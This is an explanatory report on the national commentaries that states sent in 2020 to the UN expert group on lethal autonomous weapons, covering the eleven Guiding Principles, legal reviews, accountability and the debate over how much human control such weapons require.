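# State commentaries on the 11 Guiding Principles for autonomous weapons (2020)

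## What were states asked to comment on in 2020, and who answered?

In 2020 some thirty governments and groups of governments sent papers, called commentaries, to a United Nations expert group in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The expert group's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, had invited states to explain how they put into practice the eleven Guiding Principles on such weapons that the group had affirmed in 2019.

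### The treaty and the expert group

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with about 125 parties whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and the GGE has led the talks since 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is open to every CCW party rather than being a panel of chosen specialists. Observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also take part, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter on the 2019 talks. The parties deliberately kept the group's mandate broad because, after three years of informal talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was. The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, so one delegation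 can hold up a text that all the others accept.

In 2020 the states had no agreed definition of LAWS. In 2024 the group settled provisionally on a working description, which is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage a target without further intervention by an operator. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by Article 36, reproduces this description. (Article 36 is a British non-profit that shares its name with a treaty provision on weapons reviews.) Most delegations had this kind of weapon in mind in 2020, though some thought only of future machines with advanced artificial intelligence and others of any weapon that strikes on the basis of sensor data.

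Much of the debate concerns three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires an attacker to direct force only at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to reduce that harm. In *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States gives the examples of notices to mariners, monitoring the weapon while it operates, and torpedoes that sink if they miss. All three rules require a judgement about a particular situation. Minor (2020) writes in *'Autonomous' weapons*, an analysis for Article 36, that this is difficult with a weapon that matches sensor readings to a stored target profile, because its user does not know in advance the exact time, place and object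 of the strike.

### The eleven Guiding Principles

The principles open with a short preamble. International law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's continued work, and the states affirmed what follows "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In paraphrase, the principles are these:

- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including any LAWS that states may develop or use.
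- (b) Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This holds for the whole life cycle of the weapon.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms and come at various stages, and its quality and extent depend on such things as the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon as a whole.
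- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, among other ways by keeping them within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists getting hold of them.
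- (g) Risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help in upholding compliance with IHL and other legal obligations.
- (i) States should not anthropomorphize the technology when they craft policy, that is, treat machines as though they were human agents.
- (j) Talks and policy measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
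- (k) The CCW, which seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations, is an appropriate framework for the subject.

Ten of the eleven principles date from 2018, when the GGE listed them as "possible" guiding principles. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added principle (c), which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe as a sign of how much attention human control was getting by then. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven that November.

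The principles offer little as rules of conduct, and several repeat duties that states already had. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), which reads them paragraph by paragraph, finds that (a) adds nothing, since no state in the talks had argued that IHL did not apply, and that (e) restates an existing treaty obligation. It attributes (h) mainly to the United States, which wanted to balance the view that the technology brings only harm. It finds (c) useful, but only as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". That principle ties human involvement to legal compliance but gives little guidance on how much involvement is needed, or what kind.

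The principles became more important in 2019, when the GGE agreed to use them as a basis for its next task. It was to spend 2020 and 2021 on recommendations about "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for LAWS, in time for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Nobody had defined this framework, which could mean a treaty, a political declaration or a collection of good practices. States probably accepted the phrase partly because it was ambiguous.

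### The chair's request

Kārkliņš set out his plan on 1 and 2 April 2020 at the Berlin Forum, an online conference hosted by the German government, with more than 300 registered participants from 70 countries. Geyer and Acheson (2020) describe it in *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum*. He had asked the CCW parties for national commentaries on the "operationalisation" of the eleven principles, meaning what a state does to carry them out. He wanted to identify what the national approaches had in common, and hoped that discussing those common points would lead to the international framework. He proposed to start drafting a final document in 2020 for adoption in 2021. Speaking personally, he also urged the group to focus on the idea that humans should always control the application of lethal force, and to leave aside the technical discussion of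 weapon systems.

Kārkliņš asked for recommendations on the normative and operational framework and, to that end, for papers on how states carry out the principles "at the national level". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, quotes the request in its submission, *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020). A government could describe its own procedures or make proposals for all states, so the papers differ. Finland offered "food for thought". Brazil sent a roadmap for the group and a set of working definitions. The United States drafted conclusions for the GGE to adopt.

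The pandemic disrupted the GGE's plans to meet on 22–26 June and 10–14 August. The organisers cancelled the June session, and states and civil society had until 1 August to send in commentaries, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a page by the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Bruun, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a review of 2020 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the invitation as a way to keep the talks going while formal meetings were in doubt. It did serve that purpose, but it was already part of the chair's plan in early April, when nobody yet knew whether the June session would go ahead.

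States disagreed over whether to meet at all. France, the United States and most others favoured online or hybrid sessions, while Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing unequal technology and time differences. The group met in hybrid form on 21–25 September, without Russia. Its new chair, Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had led the 2019 talks, had introduced himself by letter on 27 August. At the September session, Kārkliņš, by then a former chair, presented his working paper on what the commentaries had in common.

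Gjorgjinski's summary, issued in April 2021, and several later analyses draw on speeches from that week as well as the written submissions. A position reported from "the 2020 discussions" may therefore not appear in the state's commentary.

### Objections to the principles as a starting point

Some participants disliked the exercise from the start. At the Berlin Forum, Pamela Moraga of Chile's mission in Geneva described the principles as the minimum the group had managed to agree on. She argued that states had written them to guide the GGE's own deliberations, and neither could nor should implement them at home. Doing so would give the principles a binding status they did not have. It would also skew the debate towards states that work on autonomous weapons and against states that want a prohibition, presumably because the former have the most practice to report.

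The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made the same complaint in writing, saying the principles "were never supposed to be an end in themselves" or to provide the structure or outcome of the CCW's work. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) had already warned that spending time on the principles instead of the competing proposals for a way forward could prejudice the debate. Part of the political background to this suspicion was that France and Germany had promoted the eleven principles as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic initiative. Article 36 observed that the two governments could now say they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the wording of the principles had not changed.

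Article 36 bases its case on the text of the principles. The preamble refers to the group's continued work, and principles (i) and (j) both mention "potential" policy measures, which makes little sense if the principles are themselves the policy. The critics are right on that narrow point, and some governments agreed with them. Algeria, for example, said in September that the principles were not an end in themselves.

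The United States read the same text more broadly. In its commentary, it described the principles as "a foundation for the GGE's future work" that can also guide states in developing and using the technology responsibly. It called them "a cohesive framework" in which each principle reinforces the others: work on what IHL requires under (a) helps a state conduct the legal review in (e), and that review is a chance to examine human-machine interaction under (c) and risks under (g). This is consistent with the preamble, since a foundation is not an end product either, but it extends the principles from a guide for negotiators to a guide for armed forces, which is the step Chile opposed. The written answers split along similar lines. According to Bruun, the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a large grouping of mostly developing states, held that the principles needed further work, whereas Finland and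 France thought they were ready for use at national level.

The submissions did not confirm the critics' worst fears. The request was loose enough that some opponents of the weapons used their papers to call for new law. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities* (2020), delivered in the September session, repeated that the principles were not an end in themselves but acknowledged that the exercise had led to more substantive discussions. Minor, writing for an organisation that had been scathing about the principles a year earlier, found "much useful material" in the results.

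### Who answered

The fullest list comes from Human Rights Watch, in a report of 2021 on the September meeting. It names 28 states that wrote on their own:

- in Europe, Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom;
- in the Americas, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Panama, the United States and Venezuela;
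- in Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific, Australia, China, Israel and Japan;
- in Africa, Mauritius and South Africa.

Venezuela also submitted a paper on behalf of the NAM. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand submitted a joint commentary. Austria, Brazil and Germany also submitted their own papers, so 34 states submitted at least one text, alone or jointly, not counting the NAM's. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also contributed.

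Other sources give different totals. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 states, the NAM and civil society organisations. Minor counts 30 from states. The Human Rights Watch list also has 30 entries without the Red Cross, although Human Rights Watch gives the total as 30 with the Red Cross included. The counts probably differ because of the sources used and late submissions. Bruun refers her readers to the UN meeting website, while Minor also used papers that delegations had shared by email. Finland's commentary is dated 1 June, but Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates the Italian and Israeli papers 31 August and the American one 1 September, a month past the deadline. That list omits Colombia, Panama and Sweden and files Brazil's two texts under working papers.

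The same web page lists "Austrialia" in the joint group. This is a mistake for Austria, which both Human Rights Watch and Minor name. A commentary on the eleven principles by Canada (2022) does not belong in the count. The text is undated, the online copy appears to date from July 2022, and no list of the 2020 submissions includes it.

India and Pakistan are the most notable states that did not submit a national commentary. Both spoke at the September session, as did Argentina, Norway, South Korea and Turkey, which had not submitted their own papers either. Algeria, Peru, the Philippines and Sri Lanka also submitted no national commentary, but they and Pakistan argued at the session for a legally binding instrument. These five states were party to the NAM's joint paper as members, so a count of national commentaries alone leaves them out.

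## What did the commentaries agree on, and what did states say they do at home?

Kārkliņš's working paper for the September session, CCW/GGE.1/2020/WP.1 (the commonalities paper), lists six points that recurred in the written commentaries. Most of them repeat a Guiding Principle or put off a decision, so a government could accept all six without changing what it does. The measures that governments described for their own armed forces are more specific, though much of this material is text they wanted the GGE to adopt.

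### The six common points

In Bruun's summary, the points are these:

1. **IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use.** This repeats principle (a) and adds no duty. Kārkliņš wrote of international law "including" IHL. That is slightly wider than (a) and could take in human rights law, whose absence from the principles Article 36 (2019) had criticised.
2. **The Guiding Principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle.** A state that agrees cannot leave every question to the commander in the field, but it can still decide for itself what to do at each stage.
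3. **States need to do more work on the type and extent of human involvement or control.** This commits them to further talks and to no particular kind of control. Bruun gives compliance with the law as the purpose of this work. Minor and Human Rights Watch (2020) report a further purpose, which is to respond to ethical concerns.
4. **States need national measures to ensure that they can use LAWS lawfully.** Each government may choose its own.
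5. **Legal reviews must pay particular attention to the unique characteristics of these technologies.** This asks the most of states, because it adds to principle (e) something that reviewers have to examine. It refers, however, to reviews under a treaty that some military powers have not joined.
6. **The CCW remains the appropriate framework.** This repeats principle (k) and leaves open what the CCW should produce. Brazil wanted a new protocol, as it explained in two papers reprinted in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a volume from the Brazilian foreign ministry's foundation. The United States valued the GGE as a place for "substantive, non-politicized dialogue on IHL issues" and for its reports by consensus.

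It is unclear which commentaries Kārkliņš had read when he wrote this. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the paper 1 September, but Reaching Critical Will dates it 15 September. If the earlier date is right, he is unlikely to have taken full account of the Italian, Israeli and American commentaries, which are dated 31 August or 1 September. However, UNODA's dates are not always reliable, since its list dates one of Brazil's 2020 papers to October 2022.

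Dustin Lewis, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, doubts that the agreement went very deep. His Just Security article about the September session, *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*, refers to the "purported commonalities" and takes the one on IHL as its example. Lewis considers it vital that states reaffirm IHL, but he finds "seemingly irreconcilable positions" behind their generic wording on whether the existing rules are adequate. He attributes the deadlock partly to the lack of a definition and partly to disagreement about what the law already permits.

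The written papers support Lewis. In an informal translation that he quotes, Russia asserts that its highly autonomous systems already "significantly contribute" to compliance with distinction and proportionality. It argues that they remove risks arising from the operator's mental state, tiredness or "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". Brazil considers the existing rules insufficient for fully responsible use, yet both governments can agree that IHL regulates LAWS.

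The United States and Brazil also draw different conclusions from the same rules. Under the American draft conclusions, a commander may lawfully activate a weapon without intending to strike any specific target. The weapon's use satisfies the rule of distinction if it operates in an area that is itself a military objective, or if it selects military targets reliably enough, as when a vehicle's protection system shoots down incoming projectiles. The commander must also weigh the expected civilian harm, using information about who will be in the area and how well the weapon performs. Brazil worries that the operator may not be sure of the final target, or of when and where the weapon will strike. It concludes that people must remain able to supervise and stop the weapon. The two states would probably agree on missile defence, where Brazil accepts more autonomy, but not on attacks in populated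 areas.

### Legal reviews

The legal review in principle (e) comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires the protocol's parties to check whether they can use a new weapon lawfully. Bruun reports that most delegations told the GGE these reviews were critical.

The United States is not a party to the protocol. In its commentary, it says it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states through their general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. It does conduct reviews and calls them "a good practice". Principle (e) is compatible with this position because it begins "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". A government that denies having the obligation can endorse the principle and still treat the review as voluntary, although it remains bound by the rules against unlawful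 weapons.

The United States says in its commentary that lawyers should advise regularly while a weapon is being developed or acquired, starting early enough to influence its design. They should record their conclusions in a formal opinion at the end, and review the weapon again if engineers modify it or the armed forces plan to use it in a significantly different way. The reviewers ask whether the weapon is unlawful in all circumstances, for example because nobody could use it while complying with distinction and proportionality. Comparing it with existing lawful weapons may help. They should also suggest ways to reduce civilian harm. These tasks require an understanding of the weapon's likely effects in different settings, which the United States wants reviewers to get from realistic testing.

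Chile and Switzerland were less confident in reviews. According to Bruun, they pointed to the lack of transparency about national procedures and the technical difficulty of reviewing LAWS, and asked states to share more information. Her account combines the commentaries with the September speeches, and Chile's only commentary was the joint one. Without more transparency, other governments cannot tell whether a review was thorough, or whether two states would reach the same conclusion about the same weapon.

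Brazil's papers suggest why the technical problem is hard. Brazil argues that a system that learns may override parameters in its own software, which makes it "essentially unpredictable in the long run". Reviewers might then approve a weapon that later behaves differently from the one they tested. The American proposal to repeat the review after a modification works well for changes that engineers make, but it does not settle whether learning counts as a modification. Brazil's description applies only to autonomous weapons that learn after deployment, and not all of them do.

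All these governments favoured some exchange of information, but on different terms. The United States would share good practices "where appropriate", subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. Brazil wanted to exchange more, including national directives, rules of engagement and accountability measures. Canada, in its later commentary, reported a permanent review of all its weapons systems and saw merit in "exploring information sharing options".

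### Responsibility and the accountability gap

On principles (b) and (d), which cover responsibility and accountability, the United States proposed that the GGE spell out how existing law applies. In its account, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits and for all acts of its armed forces. Individuals are responsible under IHL for their own decisions, according to their role and authority, and cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming a machine. Anyone judging those decisions must consider only the information available at the time. The United States also wrote that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions is "not a violation of IHL as such".

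Critics fear an accountability gap, where a weapon does serious harm and nobody is legally responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon passes its tests, a trained operator activates it on sound information, and a sensor fault makes it hit a bus. Under the American conclusions, the operator has probably broken no rule. The state is probably not responsible under IHL either, because state responsibility requires a wrongful act.

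A defender of the American position can reply that the same is true when an ordinary missile's guidance fails. The words "as such" also matter, because a commander who ignored known faults or neglected feasible precautions could still have broken the law. The harder case is a weapon that works as its engineers intended but does something its user did not foresee. Calling this a malfunction would excuse too much, but it may be hard to find a person whose decision caused it.

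Brazil raised this problem when it asked who would answer for the "eventual unintended result" of using an autonomous weapon. It said that good faith and sound judgement may not be enough if the user lacks control over the weapon, and it wanted liability to cover recklessness and negligence as well as intent. It also suggested requiring a supervisor to enter a password before the weapon switches from semi-automatic to fully autonomous mode. This would identify who made the decision, but would not show whether it was reasonable.

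Another way to narrow the gap is to consider the accountability of the weapon's designers and developers. Bruun reports that Brazil, Germany and the United States all suggested this. The American commentary lists designers and developers alongside procurement officials, commanders and operators, but holds each person responsible only for "decisions governed by IHL". This probably limits developers' accountability a good deal, because IHL mainly regulates conduct in armed conflict and governs few of the decisions a programmer makes in peacetime. Brazil looked beyond IHL to professional and commercial rules, proposing conferences with industry and scientists on certification, IHL benchmarks for AI engineers, corporate codes of conduct and government procurement.

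For the armed forces, the United States listed familiar practices: a clear chain of command, military discipline, procedures for reporting possible violations, investigations and punishment. It added that personnel should follow the established procedures for a weapon and not modify it without authorisation. Investigating an autonomous weapon also depends on finding out why it acted as it did. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) reports that Argentina raised this point orally in September, saying it wanted people to be able to identify and explain a system's errors afterwards.

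Principle (i), on not treating machines as persons, bears on legal responsibility. The United States reasons that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, so "smart" weapons can no more violate it than "dumb" ones can. A machine is not a moral agent standing between its user and the result. The United States also warns, on technical grounds, that people who think of machines in human terms may misjudge what the machines can do. Brazil is more willing to describe machines as "intelligent" and as making their own decisions, but it also insists that commanders cannot hand over their legal duties to "inanimate machines". This shared view rules out blaming the weapon, but it does not establish which person is responsible.

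### Security, testing and training

On principle (f), which covers security, the United States cited Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires safety devices, protection against tampering and information security, to limit the consequences if a weapon attacks an unintended target or unauthorised people gain control of it. Brazil's roadmap also covers hacking and false data, and proposes a network of officials from foreign and science ministries. They would exchange practices and discuss verification and ways to keep the weapons from terrorists.

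Canada's later paper answers principle (f) with a single line that refers the reader to its legal review. That is probably not enough, because a lawful weapon can still be easy to steal or hack. The United States observes that IHL does not specifically address some of the issues under (f).

On principle (g), which concerns risk, Bruun reports that Australia, Finland, Sweden and the United States proposed risk assessments, adequate training and more use of legal advisers to deal with weapons whose effects are hard to predict. Bruun does not specify whether they did so in writing or in the September session. Germany and the United States also recommended rigorous testing and training to support accountability. The reasoning is that commanders can fairly be held accountable for a weapon's effects only if they had a chance to learn what those effects were likely to be.

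The United States gave more detail on testing and training. It said that engineers should verify and test a system before the armed forces field it, so that it performs as anticipated, and that the relevant authorities should certify that operators are properly trained. The controls should be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the state of the system and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Risk assessment lets a government weigh a weapon's benefits against its dangers and adjust the weapon during development.

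In its commentary, the United States also asks the GGE to extend its 2019 list of risks and remedies. The delegation put this a little more cautiously in September, saying that the group "should consider" doing so, in a statement the United States published as *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020).

### Existing practice or proposed text?

The more detailed papers contain more recommendations than accounts of national practice. The United States presents most of its material on principles (a) to (e) as draft conclusions or good practices for the GGE. Some of this reflects what its forces do; for instance, it says that Directive 3000.09 contains its measures on testing, training and controls. On legal reviews, it says only that its practice is "robust" and then lists steps that every state should take, so the list is weaker evidence of American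 procedure than it first appears.

Bruun also presents the measures she attributes to Australia, Finland and Sweden as suggestions. Russia described weapons it already had, but the passage Lewis quotes gives no test results or other data to support the claim about compliance. Lewis notes that states on the other side of the dispute question whether anyone can satisfactorily verify such arguments. Brazil's two papers report no domestic procedures. Its roadmap responds to a request for national practice by proposing that states share theirs with the GGE.

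## How much human control did states want, and over what?

Nearly all the governments that took part in 2020 wanted people to keep some role in the use of autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about what that role should be. Principle (c) refers only to "human-machine interaction", which leaves the question open. Belgium and Ireland proposed the principle, according to a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Both countries later signed the joint commentary, which calls for much more than interaction.

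### Control, judgement or intent

"Interaction" commits states to very little, because switching a weapon on counts as interaction. "Human control", which Brazil and many European states preferred, implies that a person can decide, or at least limit, what the weapon does. "Human-machine teaming", associated with the United Kingdom and the United States, suggests that people and machines share a task, but doesn't specify who does what. In its commentary, the United States wrote that weapons should "effectuate the intent" of the people who command and operate them, which includes obeying IHL and not hitting unintended targets. Minor reports that Israel also described weapons as tools for carrying out human intent.

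A rule that weapons must carry out human intent mainly requires them to be reliable, whereas a rule that humans must control them could exclude even a reliable weapon. Suppose a commander with good information launches a weapon that nobody can recall, and it hits what she meant it to hit. The weapon has carried out her intent, but it is doubtful whether she controlled it.

The United States also had a legal reason for avoiding the term. In September its delegation said that IHL does not require "human control" as such. According to the U.S. government's *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the aim of the law is that weapons be used consistently with distinction, proportionality and precautions. On this view control is one means of obeying the law, and a commander may have others. Gjorgjinski's summary of the session, which Human Rights Watch quotes, records a "widely held view that IHL requires human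 control, involvement or judgement". A government that rejects a duty of control can still agree with that wording, because it offers judgement as an alternative.

Later legal discussion has narrowed the gap a little. Participants in a workshop held by the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2023) widely agreed that IHL permits only limited reliance on autonomous weapons. They gave four reasons: some rules address humans specifically, nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, some judgements depend on context in ways that technical indicators cannot capture, and unlimited reliance would conflict with the principles of humanity and the public conscience. They still disagreed about what the limits are.

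Brazil opposed the American vocabulary most directly. In the second of its papers reprinted by FUNAG, it calls "judgment" and "intent" subjective and "control" objective. For Brazil, judgment concerns doctrine, such as when commanders may deploy a weapon and under which rules of engagement. Control concerns the operation of the weapon through its interface and modes (off, stand-by, manual, semi-automatic and automatic). Brazil argues that AI widens the "cognitive distance" between the decision to activate a weapon and the consequences of the attack, so even a commander with sound judgment may get an attack she did not intend.

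Brazil is persuasive about unintended attacks, but less so about the objectivity of control. An inspector can check that a weapon has a semi-automatic mode, but finding out whether the operator considered the target or just approved whatever appeared on the screen is as hard as assessing anyone's judgement. Brazil concedes that control and judgement are "necessarily interlinked".

In the September speeches, "human control" was the more popular term. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used it, by Human Rights Watch's count, and at least 16 of them referred to "meaningful human control". States differed on what humans should control. Mexico and Sweden spoke of control over the use of force, while most delegations that addressed the point spoke of control over weapons, often throughout the life cycle. Argentina, Costa Rica and South Africa wanted both. An air-defence battery with a working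 off switch is arguably under control as a weapon, even if nobody chose the particular aircraft it shoots down. Human Rights Watch prefers "use of force" because it also covers policing, where human rights law applies, and does not depend on predicting future machines.

The United Kingdom does not fit clearly into either camp. Replying to campaigners, the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) promised that the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control" and named human-machine interaction as a key focus for the GGE. It also referred to an expert paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*. UNODA dates that paper 18 November 2020, two months after the session, so it is separate from the British commentary and Kārkliņš could not have drawn on it. In its *Letter to the UK government*, Article 36 welcomed the paper and urged Britain to build support for the useful material it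 had already given the GGE on human control.

British assurances also depended on what counted as autonomous. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to a parliamentary committee, describes a since-withdrawn military doctrine that reserved "fully autonomous" for machines able to understand "higher-level intent". Critics thought machines might never meet this standard, in which case a promise not to field fully autonomous machines would exclude very little. By the time of its Defence AI Strategy, the government called weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase quoted in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*.

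The rival terms have since partly merged. A working paper by Argentina and 22 other states (2022), including seven of the nine signatories of the joint commentary, refers to "human control and judgement over the use of force". In 2025 the GGE's chair circulated a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. This phrase includes both sides' terms but leaves open what a given context requires. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that the paper treated control only as a matter of complying with IHL and left out human rights law and ethics.

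### The proposed elements of control

The 2020 papers were more specific about what control consists of than about what to call it. Brazil adopted a scheme from a report by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, in which people can control the weapon's parameters, the environment where they use it, and its operation through human-machine interaction. *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found these three approaches widely accepted as practical limits on autonomous weapons, although the meaning of control remained among the GGE's most contentious topics.

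Minor went through 30 state commentaries and working papers and noted which elements they raised:

| Element | How many papers | Examples Minor gives |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | At least 14 | None by name |
| Contact, supervision, recall or self-destruction | At least 14 | None by name |
| Predictability or foreseeability | More than 10 | None by name |
| Users' understanding of the weapon | Several | Finland, United States |
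| Limits on the context of use | Several | Austria, Portugal |
| Limits on the task or operation | A number | Austria, Portugal |
| Limits on types of target | Some | Spain, Sweden, joint commentary |

These figures count mentions, so they do not show that 14 governments would accept a binding limit on time and area, or that those governments had similar limits in mind. Minor was looking for material that would support Article 36's proposals, and she warns that the states she cites may not share her interpretation.

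The joint commentary matters most here because nine governments agreed on its wording. It calls for "reliability and predictability in the identification, selection and engagement of targets". Because this covers each step of an attack, a missile that reliably hits whatever it has selected would not meet the requirement if nobody could predict what it would select. The nine states also raised limits on the types of target. Minor thinks that their text, like the Dutch commentary, could imply a reason for limiting time and area as well, which is that the application of force should stay close to the legal judgement behind it. For example, a commander who assesses a village at noon has not assessed what it will be like at midnight. The nine states wanted both prohibitions and positive obligations, and tied human control to ethics as well as law. Ireland cited the paper on the link to ethics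 in September, calling control "intrinsically linked" to ethical and moral considerations.

Some national papers went further on particular points. Switzerland proposed that limits on a weapon's target profile should depend on the operational environment. A profile that is safe at sea might be far too broad in a town. Switzerland was also concerned about systems that might "evolve", and Sweden about systems that "set their own goals". Germany and Spain wanted systems to be explainable, and Spain added that designers should make sure people can understand how the systems work. The Netherlands, Austria and Germany explicitly linked this understanding to legal compliance. Many of these governments, along with Finland, Israel and Japan, accepted that the right level of control varies with the weapon and its setting.

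France placed the discussion in the context of individual attacks. Article 36 supports this because it directs attention to what a person decides on a particular occasion rather than to a machine's general properties. But if a weapon patrols for hours and strikes three vehicles, somebody still has to decide whether that was one attack or three. Minor's suggestion to limit how many times a weapon can apply force after activation would help, because it would stop one decision from authorising an open-ended series of strikes.

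Article 36 was less happy with the long lists of technical features. Minor argues that states should agree on the principles of human control before considering mechanisms to support them. A self-destruct device, for example, can help to limit how long a weapon operates, but states cannot judge whether it does so adequately until they have decided how long is too long. She also argues that because law addresses human decisions, rules about conduct are likely to outlast rules about particular equipment, and that some of the proposed features are as hypothetical as the weapons they are meant to control.

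This is right about the order of work, but rules on conduct are not enough. An operator cannot recall a munition that has no radio link, even if the rules require it. Once states have settled the principle, they will still have to tell engineers what to build. Even with a radio link, a recall button meets only the last of three conditions for supervision that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) set out in a working paper: the operator must be aware of the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a mechanism for doing so.

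### The three American scenarios

The United States addressed the question by looking at how armed forces use autonomous functions. Its commentary refers to three scenarios from a 2019 American paper. The scenarios differ in how much the commander knows and intends at the time.

In one kind of use, the commander has already chosen a target or group of targets and the weapon helps to hit it, as when a munition homes in on a tank selected by its operator. The United States argues that this can make attacks more precise, but that any use would be unlawful if the added functions made it impossible to use the weapon in line with distinction and proportionality.

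In another scenario, the machine informs a human decision, for instance by marking an object as a probable military target. The commander must assess the available information in good faith. Whether she may rely on the machine depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether she weighs its output appropriately against other intelligence, and how urgently she has to decide. A person still chooses the target, so the machine is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but the same doubts about control can arise if she has only seconds to check its suggestion.

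In the remaining scenario, which is the controversial one, the weapon selects and attacks targets that the operator did not know of when activating it. The United States considers this lawful if the area is itself a military objective or the weapon selects military targets with "sufficient reliability", if the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and if the user takes feasible precautions. The estimate of harm should account for the presence of civilians, the weapon's performance, the danger to civilians when the weapon strikes a proper target, the number of military targets in the area, and the effect of any precautions.

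The United States does not say how much reliability is enough. It also takes a broad view of the military advantage to be weighed, which may include diverting the enemy's attention or influencing where its forces move. Patrolling an area could therefore count as a military advantage even if the weapon never found a target there.

### Two weapons compared

Examples show where this approach meets the joint commentary's criteria and where it diverges from them. The first is an active protection system, mounted on an armoured vehicle, that detects an incoming rocket and fires an interceptor at it. The operator does not know in advance which rocket will arrive, but incoming projectiles are military objectives, and testing can measure how consistently the system recognises them. The main danger is to people standing near the vehicle when the interceptor goes off. A commander can reduce this danger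 by keeping people away or by leaving the system off in a crowded street.

The joint criteria lead to much the same result. The system attacks one narrow type of target, covers only a short distance from the vehicle, and lets the crew decide when to switch it on. Nobody has time to intervene while it engages a single rocket, so the ICRC's conditions for supervision are not met during the engagement. Brazil would accept this, since Brazil allows "greater flexibility" for defence against missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) likewise argue that some defensive systems need milder human control than other weapons.

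Now suppose the same army launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, to circle over 100 square kilometres for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes a general movement in this direction, from fixed defensive weapons located with their operators to systems that cover larger areas, operate for longer and may have more complex target profiles.

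An area of that size would rarely be a military objective as a whole, so under the American test the commander would have to depend on the munition's reliability. Suppose the munition recognises 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. If the area holds 50 of each, the munition will flag about 48 vehicles, of which only one in a hundred will be civilian. If the area holds 2 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones, the munition will flag about 7, of which roughly 5 will be civilian. Because the munition is equally accurate in both cases, a test result alone cannot show that an attack would be lawful, and the American list is right to include the number of military targets in the area.

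The launch among 500 civilian vehicles would also fail the joint criteria. The two approaches differ when there are many enemy vehicles and few civilians. A good estimate at launch of who will be in the area over the next two hours can satisfy the American conditions. Under those conditions, monitoring is one possible precaution, required only if feasible. If the joint commentary means to keep force close in time and place to the legal judgement, two hours and 100 square kilometres may be too long and too large, however good the sensor. Brazil goes further for offensive attacks, especially in populated areas, where it wants more human control and the ability to override the machine. An enemy could remove that ability by jamming the radio link.

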